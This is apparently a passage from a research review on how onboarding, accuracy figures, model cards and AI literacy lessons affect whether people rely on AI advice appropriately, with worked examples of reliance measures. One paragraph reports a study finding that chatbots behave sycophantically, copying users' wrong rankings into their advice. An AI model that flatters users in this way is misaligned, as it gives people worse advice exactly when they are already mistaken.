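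It is hard to estimate how large the benefit would be elsewhere, because the workers knew little about the tasks and the weak groups were unusually common. Experts might spot an AI's failures without help or pay less attention to a description of them. If an AI had the same accuracy in each group but really was 90% accurate overall, the weak groups would make up about 8% of its cases instead of a third, and any overall gain from people correcting it there would be less than a quarter as large.

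### When the description appears on the case itself

To use a description they read earlier, people have to remember it, notice that a new case fits it, and act on it. In this experiment, the description appeared next to each case it applied to, so participants only had to act on it. They didn't have to count the words in a review or recognize that a bird belonged to a tricky pair.

Much of the benefit can disappear in those omitted steps. In the invented example of an AI with 80% accuracy, the gain fell from 8.75 points to 2.5 for a user who often misjudged which cases belonged to the failure region. The experiment tests what people do with a warning, and the result would probably be worse if they had to match cases to descriptions themselves.

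Designers can leave the matching to a program, as IntegrAI does with its reminders, but how well this works depends on the description. A program can easily count exclamation marks. For a description about red-headed woodpeckers, it can't check which bird a photo shows, because that is the task, but it could display the notice whenever the AI names either of the two woodpeckers. A failure region such as "voice messages about sports" is harder to match, because the program needs a second AI to recognize the topic, and that AI will also make errors.

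If a program can find the weak cases, a simpler option is to hide the AI's answer on them and let people decide alone. On the woodpeckers, people without an AI did as well as people with a description, as far as the experiment could tell. A description is better than hiding the answer only if people can combine the AI's answer with the warning, for instance by switching to the other species.

People could also safely take the absence of a warning as a good sign, since a third of the cases carried one and the AI was right on 95% of the rest. With a real system, they often could not, because most errors may lie outside the described groups, as GPT-4o's did on grade-school math. If warnings make people more confident in the AI's other answers, people could then accept more of those errors.

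### A single accuracy figure

Many products come with information that users read once before starting. The shortest is a single accuracy figure, like the 90% that Cabrera and colleagues announced.

Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, tested how much it matters to tell people an AI's accuracy. In their first experiment, 1,994 crowd workers read descriptions of 40 real speed dates and predicted whether one person would want to see the other again. After each prediction, they saw the AI's prediction and could change their own. Some had read beforehand that the AI was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate on earlier data, and the others had read nothing about its accuracy. Each figure was true, because the researchers had built four models with these accuracies that made identical predictions on the 40 dates.

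People told that the AI was 90% or 95% accurate switched to its prediction more often than those told 60%, 70% or nothing. The stated figure accounted for about 6% of the variation in how often people switched. After 20 dates, a screen showed people their own accuracy and the AI's, which was always 80%. From then on, the stated figure accounted for only 1.4% of the variation. A bonus of ten cents per right answer made no difference.

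In a second experiment, with 757 people, Yin and colleagues varied the accuracy that people observed. Among those who learned that the AI had gotten only 55% of the first 20 dates right, the stated accuracy they had read, 60% or 90%, no longer had a significant effect. It still had an effect among those who learned that the AI had gotten all 20 right. A third experiment, with 1,042 people, compared stated accuracies of 50% and 90%. This larger difference had an effect even after people had seen an accuracy of 55%, so experience weakens the effect of a stated figure but does not always remove it.

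An accuracy figure can therefore change how much people rely on an AI, but it doesn't show them which answers to rely on. Yin and colleagues gave everyone the same predictions, so those who followed the AI more because of a high figure had no more reason to follow it on one date than on another. In the invented example, a user who reads "80% accurate" may become more willing to accept answers in the failure region, where only 35% are right.

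People may also misread a stated accuracy figure. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), participants judged whether hotel reviews were fake with the help of an AI's predictions. Any statement of the AI's accuracy raised their trust in its predictions, even a claim of 50%, which is no better than chance on a yes-or-no question. When the researchers also explained the 50% in terms of frequencies, the effect almost disappeared. Designers who must state a low accuracy should therefore probably not give only a percentage.

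The effect does not always appear. In Lai and colleagues' 2020 study of fake reviews, adding an accuracy statement and guidelines to the AI's predictions did not significantly increase people's trust. Participants trusted correct predictions more than incorrect ones whichever display they saw.

### What pathologists want to know

Professionals who are about to work with an AI ask for much more than a single performance figure. Cai, Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Hello AI*, interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after they saw an AI's predictions for prostate cancer. The pathologists wanted to know not only why the AI had reached a particular diagnosis, but also its known strengths and limitations, its "subjective point-of-view" and what its developers had designed it to optimize.

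The last two questions make sense because the pathologists compared the AI to a colleague whom they ask for a second opinion. They know how strict each colleague's standards are compared with their own, and they interpret the opinion accordingly. An AI trained on the diagnoses of cautious experts might likewise report cancer in borderline tissue more often than a given pathologist would. A pathologist who knows this can give less weight to its report of cancer in borderline tissue without considering the AI inaccurate.

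Knowing a tool's purpose can also keep people from using it for the wrong decision. *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* cites INFLUENCE, a program that estimates the risk that a patient's cancer will return or spread. In a study by Zhao and colleagues, it was used to guide the choice of first treatment, which its developers had not designed it to do. A list of failure regions would not have helped, because such a list describes errors on the intended task.

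The *Hello AI* group later wrote onboarding materials for an AI of this kind. *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants* (2021) describes how the materials affected pathologists' strategies when they tried out the AI, which suggests that doctors use such information. This doesn't show whether they diagnose more accurately with it, and in the tutorials by Lai and colleagues, people's opinion of a lesson was a poor guide to its effect.

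### Model cards

General information about an AI usually comes in a model card, a short document that gives the model's performance under various conditions, its intended uses, its limitations and ethical considerations. *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI*, a European interview study, compares such standardized documentation to the leaflet that comes with medication. According to the study, clinics do not yet use model cards widely, although several initiatives promote them.

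Researchers proposed model cards before anyone had shown that they change users' decisions. *Misplaced Trust* (2020) noted that there had been no conclusive test of whether such information is useful, or to whom. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) measured downloads instead of decisions. Its researchers wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and compared their weekly downloads with those of similar models. They call for larger samples before anyone draws firm conclusions. Even a clear increase in downloads would show only that developers prefer documented models, and would be little evidence of how the cards affect users' decisions.

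The experiments with IntegrAI did not isolate the effect of its human-AI card either.

*Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) tested a model card against alternatives. Each of its 60 participants, nearly all regular video game players, flew a simulated surveillance aircraft alongside one controlled by an AI. Together, the human and the AI had four minutes to identify as many targets and weapons as possible. Identifying a weapon meant flying within its range, and the AI's aircraft could withstand more damage than the human's. The best way to divide the work was therefore not obvious to someone who knew nothing about the AI.

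One group first read a six-page document about how the AI planned its path and made decisions, and about its strengths and weaknesses. Another group flew a practice round with the AI. The control group learned only how to give the AI commands.

Participants who had read the document adopted sophisticated strategies fastest and understood the AI's design more accurately, but they played cautiously, which kept them from high scores. Those who had practiced with the AI learned much of the same information by watching it and took more risks, though they felt less sure how it worked inside. In interviews, 23 of the 60 participants said it was valuable to know how the AI made decisions, and 13 named its strengths and weaknesses. Most found the two formulas behind its choices too complex to use during the game, which fits the principle that descriptions should be simple.

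Bowers and colleagues recommend combining documentation with structured practice and free exploration. Their result also shows that accurate documentation can make people too cautious. However, the AI followed fixed rules that the researchers had written, so the document could describe its behavior completely, which would be impossible for a model that has learned from data. Players also had to coordinate with the AI rather than accept or reject its answers, so the experiment measured teamwork more than reliance.

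### Limitation notices

A limitation notice is shorter than a model card and names one or more weaknesses of the AI. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested one in a preregistered experiment in October 2025 with 418 people from the UK. The AI judged whether a skin lesion was melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. For each of 15 lesions, participants saw a photo, the AI's melanoma score, a reliability score for the prediction, and a map of the areas that influenced the prediction. They rated how much they trusted the prediction and how trustworthy and accurate they thought it was.

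The researchers varied what people learned beforehand. One group saw no examples, a second saw two confident predictions, a third saw two unconfident ones, and a fourth saw one of each. The fifth group also saw one of each, and read that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photo could greatly change the AI's prediction even though the lesion was the same. The researchers confirmed that the fifth group had registered this limitation.

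Ventura and colleagues measured calibration by how far each person's ratings were from the AI's actual performance on six benchmarks. The choice of examples made no reliable difference, whether they were confident or unconfident. The notice did better, but not consistently. After adjusting for participants' prior knowledge and attitudes, the researchers found that the group that saw the notice differed significantly from the group without examples on three of the six benchmarks for trust and on four for estimated accuracy. The notice had no significant effect on answers to a general questionnaire about trust in the AI.

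Each person saw one of five sets of 15 lesions. The set they saw explained about 31% of the variation in the calibration of their trust ratings, and the onboarding explained about 3% more. Part of this is due to how the researchers measured calibration, since the sets differed in how often the AI was right and most of the benchmarks were calculated from the same sets.

The experiment provides less evidence about decisions, because participants never made a diagnosis or chose whether to accept one. The notice also warned of a general instability without identifying the kinds of cases where the AI fails, so it didn't help participants tell which of the 15 predictions were wrong. A notice such as "the AI misses a third of melanomas on the soles of the feet" would have given them a reason to doubt particular predictions. Chatbot disclaimers have the same weakness. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed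 AI advisors* (2026) describes a 400-person experiment in which a disclaimer reduced overreliance in some settings but generally did not improve appropriate reliance.

Accuracy figures for subgroups are the most obvious content for a card or notice, and Cabrera and colleagues also put them on individual cases. Yet there seems to be no controlled test from 2024 to 2026 that gave users of a single-purpose model such figures before they started and then scored their decisions. In *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (2024), where the subgroups were patients with lighter and darker skin, physicians read only that "the AI model is not perfectly accurate". The researchers withheld the figure so that it would not influence how often physicians accepted the AI's suggestions. They add that this resembles practice, where a doctor may know that an AI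 is approved for a task but not how accurate it is for the patients in their own clinic.

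## Does watching an AI fail make people more selective?

Designers often know that an AI makes mistakes but not which kinds of cases it gets wrong. They can still let users watch it fail, or teach them in general terms how such systems go wrong, in the hope that they will check its answers more carefully. But users may instead lose faith in the AI and reject its good answers along with the bad ones. Two randomized experiments tracked what people did with both good and bad answers. After such a lesson, people tended to rely on the AI less, but they did not get better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

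### Less reliance or better reliance

A lesson makes people more selective if it widens the gap between how often they accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. Suppose an AI is right on 80 of 100 cases, and a person working alone would be right 70% of the time, whether or not the AI is right. The person accepts 80% of the AI's right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. After watching the AI fail, they accept only 60% of each. The last column shows what would happen if the person became warier only of the wrong answers.

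| | Before | Drop across the board | Selective drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, of 80 | 64 | 48 | 64 |
| Wrong answers accepted, of 20 | 16 | 12 | 12 |
| Cases the person answers alone | 20 | 40 | 24 |
| Correct final answers, of 100 | 64 + 0.7 × 20 = 78 | 48 + 0.7 × 40 = 76 | 64 + 0.7 × 24 = 80.8 |

With the drop across the board, overreliance falls from 80% to 60% of the wrong answers, and a researcher who measured nothing else would call the lesson a success. But underreliance doubles, from 20% to 40% of the right answers, and the person ends up with two fewer correct answers. The general formula is:

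change in accuracy = drop in reliance × (person's accuracy − AI's accuracy)

Here that is 0.2 × (70 − 80), or −2 points. Relying less on the AI for everything therefore lowers accuracy whenever the AI is more accurate than the person. Someone who is right 90% of the time, and so more accurate than the AI, would gain two points.

### Debugging an AI's answers

*To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) adapted debugging, the practice of finding and fixing faults in a program, to teach people when to doubt an AI. It used the task from Lai and colleagues' 2020 tutorials, spotting fake hotel reviews, with an AI based on BERT, a language model from 2018. The 234 participants came from Prolific and earned a small bonus for each correct decision.

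Everyone judged ten reviews, worked through eight more, and then judged another ten. Participants first judged each of the 20 test reviews alone. They then saw the AI's verdict, with highlights on the ten words that had influenced it most, and could change their answer. The AI was right on eight reviews in each set of ten, but participants did not know this and received no feedback on the test reviews.

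The middle eight reviews were for training, and the AI was wrong on four of them. In the three debugging groups, participants said whether the AI's verdict was right and corrected any highlights they found misleading. For example, they could mark "hotel" as neutral where the AI had treated it as a sign of a fake. After each review, they learned whether the AI had been right and which highlights they had missed. A control group judged the same eight reviews in the ordinary way, without feedback.

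The table shows the averages before and after the exercise for all three debugging groups, then for the group that saw the AI's weaknesses first.

| Measure | All debugging groups | Weaknesses first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 67% → 63% | 68% → 63% |
| Switched to the AI's verdict after disagreeing with it | 34% → 28% | 39% → 29% |
| Took right advice after a wrong first answer | 38% → 30% | 43% → 29% |
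| Kept a right first answer against wrong advice | 64% → 61% | 59% → 61% |

People did not become more selective. They followed right advice less often and were no better at rejecting wrong advice, though relying less on all advice should have made them better at it. The estimate in the last row is imprecise because each person received wrong advice on only two reviews before the exercise and two after it.

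It is less certain that the exercise did harm. He and colleagues report that accuracy fell significantly after it, but they found no significant differences in how much reliance changed across the four groups, including the control group. Participants spent an average of 51 minutes on the study, so fatigue may explain some of the decline.

He and colleagues suggest that reliance fell because people saw the AI's weaknesses early. To test this, they had varied the order of the reviews. One group started with reviews that had right verdicts and helpful highlights and ended with ones that had wrong verdicts and unhelpful highlights. A second group saw the reverse order, and a third saw a random order. Participants who saw strengths first raised their estimate of the AI slightly, from 5.9 to 6.1 right verdicts out of ten, while those who saw weaknesses first lowered theirs from 6.0 to 5.6. In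 the second set of test reviews, 14 people in the strengths-first group matched or beat the AI's 80% without simply copying it, compared with nine in each of the other two debugging groups and 11 in the control group. These differences are all small, and the tests found no significant effect of order. Showing strengths first is a sensible precaution, but the experiment does not establish that it works.

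The content of the exercise may have mattered more than its order. Before the lesson, participants thought the AI was right on about six reviews in ten, but it was right on eight, so most of them needed to rely on it more. The exercise then showed them an AI that was wrong half the time. He and colleagues also chose at random whether the advice in the exercise was right or wrong, so the errors had no pattern that participants could apply to new reviews.

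The people who were least accurate on the first ten reviews also underestimated the AI most. He and colleagues connect this with He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), who studied how overestimating their own competence can lead people to rely too little on an AI. For such people, seeing the AI make errors may confirm a mistaken belief that they would do better alone.

### Reading about how AI goes wrong

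AI literacy lessons teach people how AI systems work and how to use them effectively and responsibly. They explain what causes errors but don't list the cases where a particular system fails. Chiang and Yin (2022) studied such lessons for people without technical training in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance*, and more recent experiments have tested them on chatbot users.

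Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, ran a randomized experiment with 36 final-year students at Estonian high schools. One group spent about four minutes reading a text on how ChatGPT works, its limitations, and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of real mistakes. The other group read only a short general introduction. All students then received eight math puzzles, each with a recommendation from GPT-4o, and decided whether to use it or solve the puzzle themselves. Four of the recommendations were right and four were wrong.

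Students who had read the full text accepted 49% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 56% in the group with the short introduction, a difference that was not statistically significant. They also accepted 63% of the right ones, compared with 81%, a significant difference. The gap between the two acceptance rates was therefore 14 points with the full text and 25 points with the short introduction, so if anything, the lesson made students less selective.

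Puppart and Aru doubt that the lesson made students averse to ChatGPT in general, since they would then have accepted fewer wrong recommendations too. But students did accept somewhat fewer wrong ones, and the groups were so small that the true drop could easily have been as large as the one for right recommendations (the standard error of the difference is about 10 points). The data therefore fit a general loss of confidence, like the one Dietvorst and colleagues found in 2015 in people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes.

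Students with the full text also felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but no better informed about its limitations, which they may have already known. They could not have learned from the text which puzzles GPT-4o would get wrong, and the researchers had deliberately chosen wrong solutions that looked plausible at first.

Other short texts have done better, according to Puppart and Aru's summary of earlier work. In a 2023 experiment by Morrill and Noetel, a five-minute text on AI literacy reduced both overreliance and underreliance, as a selective change would. In 2021, Chiang and Yin found that a short warning that an AI does worse on unfamiliar data significantly reduced overreliance. That warning gives people some idea of when to be careful, though the kind of case it names is broad. Puppart and Aru point out that earlier experiments used simulated AI systems,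 which people may trust differently from a chatbot they know.

People who already know more about AI do not consistently rely on it better. Puppart and Aru cite a 2021 study in which clinicians not at all familiar with machine learning were seven times more likely than extremely familiar ones to choose a treatment in line with the AI's recommendation. But Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes a study in which AI-literate ChatGPT users overestimated their own performance more than novices did. In *Misplaced Trust*, people followed wrong recommendations even when they could usually do the task themselves and had the expertise to understand signs of the system's low confidence. These comparisons cannot show what teaching would do, because people who know about AI differ from others in many ways.

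### Longer lessons and what to do about doubt

A person who doubts a chatbot's answer can, for example, ask again or reword the question instead of just accepting or rejecting the answer. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, taught students to do this in a two-hour workshop at a French middle school. Students learned how language models produce text and why they can be wrong. They then practiced predicting whether a prompt would produce a good answer, judging the answer, and improving the prompt or continuing the conversation.

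Two days later, 76 students from the workshop and 40 who had not attended solved six science problems with a chatbot, usually GPT-4o mini. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. Half of the prompts left out important information, so the chatbot was likely to give a poor answer.

| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted good prompts | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Accepted poor prompts | 51.5% | 66.7% |
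| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a poor prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average score on the problems, out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

Students from the workshop accepted significantly fewer poor prompts and about as many good ones, which looks like a selective change. But Clerc and colleagues found no significant difference between the workshop's effects on poor and good prompts, or between the groups' overall ability to tell the two apart. The follow-up questions are stronger evidence of selectivity. Students who had attended asked them about twice as often, and those who asked them tended to write better answers. Their judgments of the chatbot's answers also depended more on the quality of the prompt.

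Students without the workshop scored about 4 points lower on a problem when they replaced a good prompt with their own than when they accepted it. Workshop students did not score lower when they replaced a good prompt.

The school assigned whole classes to the workshop according to their timetables, so the groups may have differed in science ability from the start. Clerc and colleagues also had to exclude 27 workshop students who were absent on the day of the test. They deliberately did not study whether students knew when to avoid AI altogether. The test measured how students handled prompts and answers, which is related to reliance but not the same.

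A lesson can also improve the AI's answers instead of the user's judgment. Chatbots tend to be sycophantic, going along with what a user already believes. In preliminary results, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, found that users whose first answers were worse got worse advice. Teaching people about AI and prompting significantly improved the advice because the model copied users' wrong rankings less often, although errors still spread through the conversation. People who accepted as much advice as before would do better after such a lesson, so better final results do not prove that they became more selective.

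Other studies measured attitudes and intentions. Ayre, Taba and colleagues, in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, randomly assigned Australian adults without a university education to an animation, a series of images, or a control group, and analyzed the answers of 592 people. Both lessons made people less willing to ask ChatGPT riskier health questions but did not change their willingness to ask less risky ones. People became more selective based on how risky a question was, not how likely ChatGPT was to answer it correctly. The researchers asked only what people intended to do, and Clerc and colleagues found that students' questionnaire answers did not reliably predict how they dealt with the chatbot.

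In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), 141 people played the part of a language model in training and afterward rated their own AI literacy higher than a control group of 133 did (55.2 to 51.4). Trust in AI fell significantly in both groups, from 5.13 to 4.70 in the role-play group and from 4.91 to 4.54 in the control group. The researchers suggest this may be because both groups learned about AI's limitations. A drop in trust does not show whether people would doubt the AI's wrong answers more than its correct ones.

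Clerc and colleagues tested people two days after the lesson, the longest delay in any of the chatbot experiments described here whose timing is known, and they call for studies of whether the habits last. Users' general caution might fade as they get one good answer after another, or grow if they catch a serious mistake.

### Practice where nobody knows the right answer

All of these lessons assume that someone can tell whether the AI was right, which is often impossible in child welfare. A tool may predict a particular outcome from administrative records, while the worker who screens a report of maltreatment has to decide whether a family needs a visit. In *Training Towards Critical Use*, Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues (2023) therefore proposed a different goal called critical use, in which people weigh an AI's prediction against knowledge that they have and the AI lacks.

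In a randomized online experiment, novices practiced screening reports with an AI's predictions, quickly and without real consequences. They came to disagree with the AI in patterns similar to those of experienced workers. In explaining their decisions, they cited the written accounts of each case, which the AI did not have. Practice seems to have taught them a specific reason to disagree with a prediction, whereas participants in the debugging exercise learned only that the AI was sometimes wrong.

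This is evidence of selective disagreement, but not of better decisions. Experienced workers may share blind spots, and a novice who learned to disagree as they do would learn those too. Workers can also have views on how to use such a tool well. *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* (2022) describes how researchers worked with staff at a child welfare agency to design training materials for a screening tool the agency had used for more than five years. The researchers expected the work to show a need for fundamentally different tools, because some of the problems that training is supposed to solve may come from what the AI predicts.

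## How should the success of teaching be measured?

Whether a lesson appears to work depends partly on what researchers measure. Mozannar and colleagues taught people rules about GPT-3.5-turbo, but those people did not answer more exam questions correctly. Stringham and colleagues taught the same failure patterns but asked people whether they would use the AI, rather than scoring their answers, and found a clear benefit.

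### Seven scores for the same answers

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo answer the same 20 true-or-false questions. They answer each one alone, see the AI's answer, and then give a final answer. Each person's first answer is right on 13 questions, and the AI is right on 14. The last three columns show how many of each person's final answers are right.

| First answer | AI's answer | Questions | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
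|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Wrong | Right | 5 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Right | Wrong | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Before seeing any of the AI's answers, they also predicted where it would be right. Ana expected it to be right every time. Ben expected ten errors and Cleo six, and each predicted four of the AI's six actual errors.

| Measure | Formula | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
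|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team accuracy | right final answers ÷ all questions | 70% | 70% | 80% |
| Rate of using the AI | switches to the AI's answer ÷ questions where it differed from the first answer | 78% | 33% | 56% |
| Overreliance | wrong AI answers accepted ÷ all wrong AI answers | 83% | 50% | 50% |
| Underreliance | right AI answers rejected ÷ all right AI answers | 7% | 21% | 7% |
| Relative AI reliance | switches to a right AI answer ÷ questions with a wrong first answer and a right AI answer | 80% | 40% | 80% |
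| Relative self-reliance | right first answers kept ÷ questions with a right first answer and a wrong AI answer | 25% | 75% | 75% |
| Error anticipation | correct predictions about the AI ÷ all predictions | 70% | 60% | 80% |

Ana and Ben have the same team accuracy but need opposite lessons, because Ana gives up right answers when the AI disagrees and Ben ignores good advice. They differ in how often they use the AI, but a higher rate is not better or worse in itself. Ana's 70% score for anticipating the AI's errors doesn't show that she knows when it errs, because anyone who always expects the AI to be right would get the same score.

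Researchers also use the same name for different formulas. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, the formula for overreliance divides the number of correct first answers that people abandoned by the number of questions on which they and the AI disagreed. By this formula, Ana's overreliance would be 33% instead of 83%. Of the 22 studies in the review, 13 measured overreliance but only eight measured underreliance, so in some of them a lesson that merely made people warier would look better than it should.

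### Why the first answer matters

The two relative measures come from *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023). The usual measures of over- and underreliance do not distinguish judging the AI's advice from already agreeing with it. Cleo accepted three wrong answers, but on two of those questions she had already made the same mistake. The relative measures therefore count only the questions on which either the person's first answer or the AI's answer was correct, but not both.

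An experiment tested the measures with 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Half saw only the AI's verdict, and the other half also saw highlights on the words that influenced it. The AI was 86% accurate, but the researchers chose the 16 test reviews so that it was right on half of them.

With highlights, relative AI reliance rose from 29.6% to 38.9%, a change at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05). Relative self-reliance fell from 71.9% to 69.5% and final accuracy rose from 53.9% to 56.3%, but neither change was significant. Comparing only final accuracy would therefore have missed the change in relative AI reliance.

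Schemmer and colleagues conclude that people did not simply follow the AI more, because their self-reliance did not fall significantly. But the standard errors are about three points per group, so a fall of as much as ten points could have gone undetected.

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance are each easy to improve at the expense of the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance but lowered relative self-reliance, compared with explanations that highlighted features. If researchers reported only one of these measures, their choice would determine whether the examples looked like a success or a failure.

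Combining the two into one score can also mislead. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised an overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another, but did not make people better at telling right advice from wrong. In one comparison, people overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without. If an AI is right more often than not, people can raise such a score just by following it more.

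### Good decisions that turn out badly

Appropriate reliance is commonly defined, as *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) puts it, as agreeing with the AI when it is right and disagreeing when it is wrong. Suppose Cleo knows that the AI is right on 95% of a certain kind of case, and she accepts its answer on one of the 5% it gets wrong. By this definition she has relied on it inappropriately, even though accepting the answer was sensible given what she knew.

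*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) argues that this definition leads to contradictions. People with an AI often do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they should have followed it more. Yet in the same experiments, most of the lost accuracy came from accepting wrong answers, which suggests that they should have followed it less.

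Guo and colleagues instead compare people with an ideal decision-maker who knows how likely the person and the AI are to be right on each kind of case and picks the better answer. They define the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which someone goes with the AI, and split the lost accuracy into two parts:

- reliance loss = the ideal decision-maker's accuracy − the best accuracy possible at the person's reliance level
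- discrimination loss = the best accuracy possible at that level − the person's actual accuracy

They then divide both by the most that combining the person and the AI could add to the better of the two alone.

The invented AI from the start of this report, which is right on 95% of cases outside its failure region and 35% of cases inside it, shows the difference. Assume that the questions are true-or-false, that a person is right on 70% of them both inside and outside the region, and that the person's errors are independent of the AI's within each group. The ideal decision-maker follows the AI only outside the failure region, and so follows it in 63% of disagreements and gets 88.75% of the questions right.

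Someone who always follows the AI gets 80% right. Their whole loss of 8.75 points is reliance loss, because 80% is the best possible result for someone who never overrules the AI. Someone who follows the AI in a randomly chosen 63% of disagreements gets only 76.3% right. This person relies on the AI exactly as often as the ideal decision-maker, so their whole loss of 12.4 points is discrimination loss.

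A general warning can reduce only reliance loss, while a lesson about the kinds of cases where the AI fails should also reduce discrimination loss. Measuring the two losses separately would therefore work well in experiments on teaching, but it requires good estimates of how often the person and the AI are right on each kind of case.

### When people know better but cannot do better

Error anticipation can rise without any gain in team accuracy. Suppose a user has always accepted the invented AI's answers and then learns where its failure region is. When she expected every answer to be right, her predictions were correct on 80% of cases. Now she expects a wrong answer in the failure region, and her predictions are correct on 0.75 × 95 + 0.25 × 65 = 87.5% of cases.

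If she then answers the cases in the region herself and gets 35% of them right, the same as the AI, team accuracy stays at 80%. If they are multiple-choice questions about virology and she has to guess among four options, team accuracy falls to 77.5%. She has learned the lesson either way, but a test of final answers would show no benefit in the first situation and harm in the second.

This is the main argument that Stringham and colleagues make for error anticipation. They add that a user may knowingly accept an answer that is likely to be wrong if she has even less confidence in her own. Someone who knows that an answer is doubtful can also look it up or ask an expert, which most experiments don't allow.

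### The study by Stringham and colleagues

Stringham and colleagues tested this measure with the model, MMLU exam questions and failure descriptions from the earlier experiment by Mozannar and colleagues. Twenty participants read 20 questions and said for each whether they would use the AI, would not use it, or were uncertain, and why. They then learned descriptions of the AI's strengths and weaknesses and practiced applying them, with feedback. Afterward, they saw the same 20 questions again in random order. They did not have to answer any of the questions and never saw the AI's answers.

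Eighteen of the 20 participants scored higher after the lesson. The improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.0009), with a Cohen's d of 0.88. Cohen's d expresses a difference in standard deviations, and researchers usually call values above 0.8 large. Participants without graduate-level training in computer science gained 20 points on average, and the others gained 11. Some participants still scored as low as 25% after the lesson.

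The results varied greatly by subject. The table gives the share of correct responses for eight of the 15 categories.

| Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| Questions that fit no description | 0.00 | 0.63 |
| Sociology | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Elementary mathematics | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| High school computer science | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| High school statistics | 0.50 | 0.31 |
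| Machine learning | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Moral scenarios | 0.64 | 0.12 |

Scores rose in nine named subjects, and the descriptions covered all of them except business ethics. Scores fell in four subjects that the descriptions did not mention. Stringham and colleagues think that participants matched these questions to the wrong descriptions. For example, participants had learned that the AI does well on sociology-related questions, so they may have put moral scenarios in that group. They expected the AI to fail on 16 of the moral scenarios before the lesson, but on only three afterward. Mozannar and colleagues had found that the model was right on fewer than half of the questions in this subject, so the lesson made people trust the AI where they should have doubted it.

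The overall result is hard to interpret because five of the 20 questions fit none of the descriptions. Stringham and colleagues added these five to see whether people would apply the lessons too widely, and the correct response was apparently "uncertain". Before the lesson, people had no descriptions, so they could not recognize that a question fit none of them. If these five questions counted toward the overall score like the other 15, their rise from 0.00 to 0.63 alone would have raised it by about 16 points. That is about as large as the average gain, so the lesson may have added little to people's ability to anticipate errors on the other questions.

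It is also unclear how closely the score tracks the AI's actual errors. According to a caption in the paper, responses counted as correct "based on the onboarding", which suggests that the researchers scored them against the lessons. Participants lost points on machine learning by becoming more suspicious of the AI, but their suspicion was reasonable for the subject as a whole, since the model was right on fewer than half of those questions in the earlier study.

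The study had no comparison group that answered the questions twice without a lesson, so it can't separate the effect of the lesson from that of repetition. People may have thought harder the second time, or noticed what the researchers hoped to find. They can't have memorized the correct responses, because they received no feedback on the test questions.

The participants were also unusual. Stringham and colleagues first ran a pilot with six people from Prolific, but some gave nonsensical reasons and others misunderstood the task, for instance by assuming they could use other resources. Even after rewriting the instructions, the researchers trusted only two of the six to have understood. They then recruited doctoral students in language processing and their friends, who could ask questions about the task. These participants probably took more care than most users would, and they may have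 wanted the study to succeed.

Finally, the study compares error anticipation with team accuracy only indirectly, because Stringham and colleagues did not measure team accuracy. The null result on team accuracy comes from other participants who saw the AI's answers. A direct comparison would test the same people on both.

### The case for keeping team accuracy

People learn where an AI errs so that they can make better decisions, but error anticipation doesn't measure decisions. What people say they would do only roughly predicts what they do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on the AI followed its advice more often, but this explained only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it. That study asked about reliance in general, while Stringham and colleagues asked about each question separately,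 which may predict behavior better.

Error anticipation as a measure also leaves out the user's own ability, so it rewards avoiding the AI even where the user would do worse alone. When asked whether they would "use AI", people who already know the answer may say no even if they don't expect the AI to fail.

An experiment can show where a lesson failed if the same people predict the AI's errors, answer alone and then answer with the AI. If their predictions don't improve, they did not learn the pattern or could not recognize cases that fit it. If their predictions improve but they accept the same answers as before, they are not acting on what they know. If they reject more wrong answers but don't give more right ones, they lack the skill to correct the AI's mistakes.

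Another solution is to let participants get help elsewhere. Han and colleagues offered professional translations, so participants who didn't speak French could still earn credit for spotting a bad translation.

### Design choices that can decide the result

Seven of the 22 studies reviewed by Raees and Papangelis used a simulated AI, which lets researchers know exactly where the errors are and choose how common and obvious they are. Teaching can help more when errors are frequent and clear-cut, so these choices can inflate its measured benefit. The problem remains with a real AI if researchers select the cases, as Schemmer and colleagues did. Researchers who do this should also estimate team accuracy for the mix of cases that users would meet in practice.

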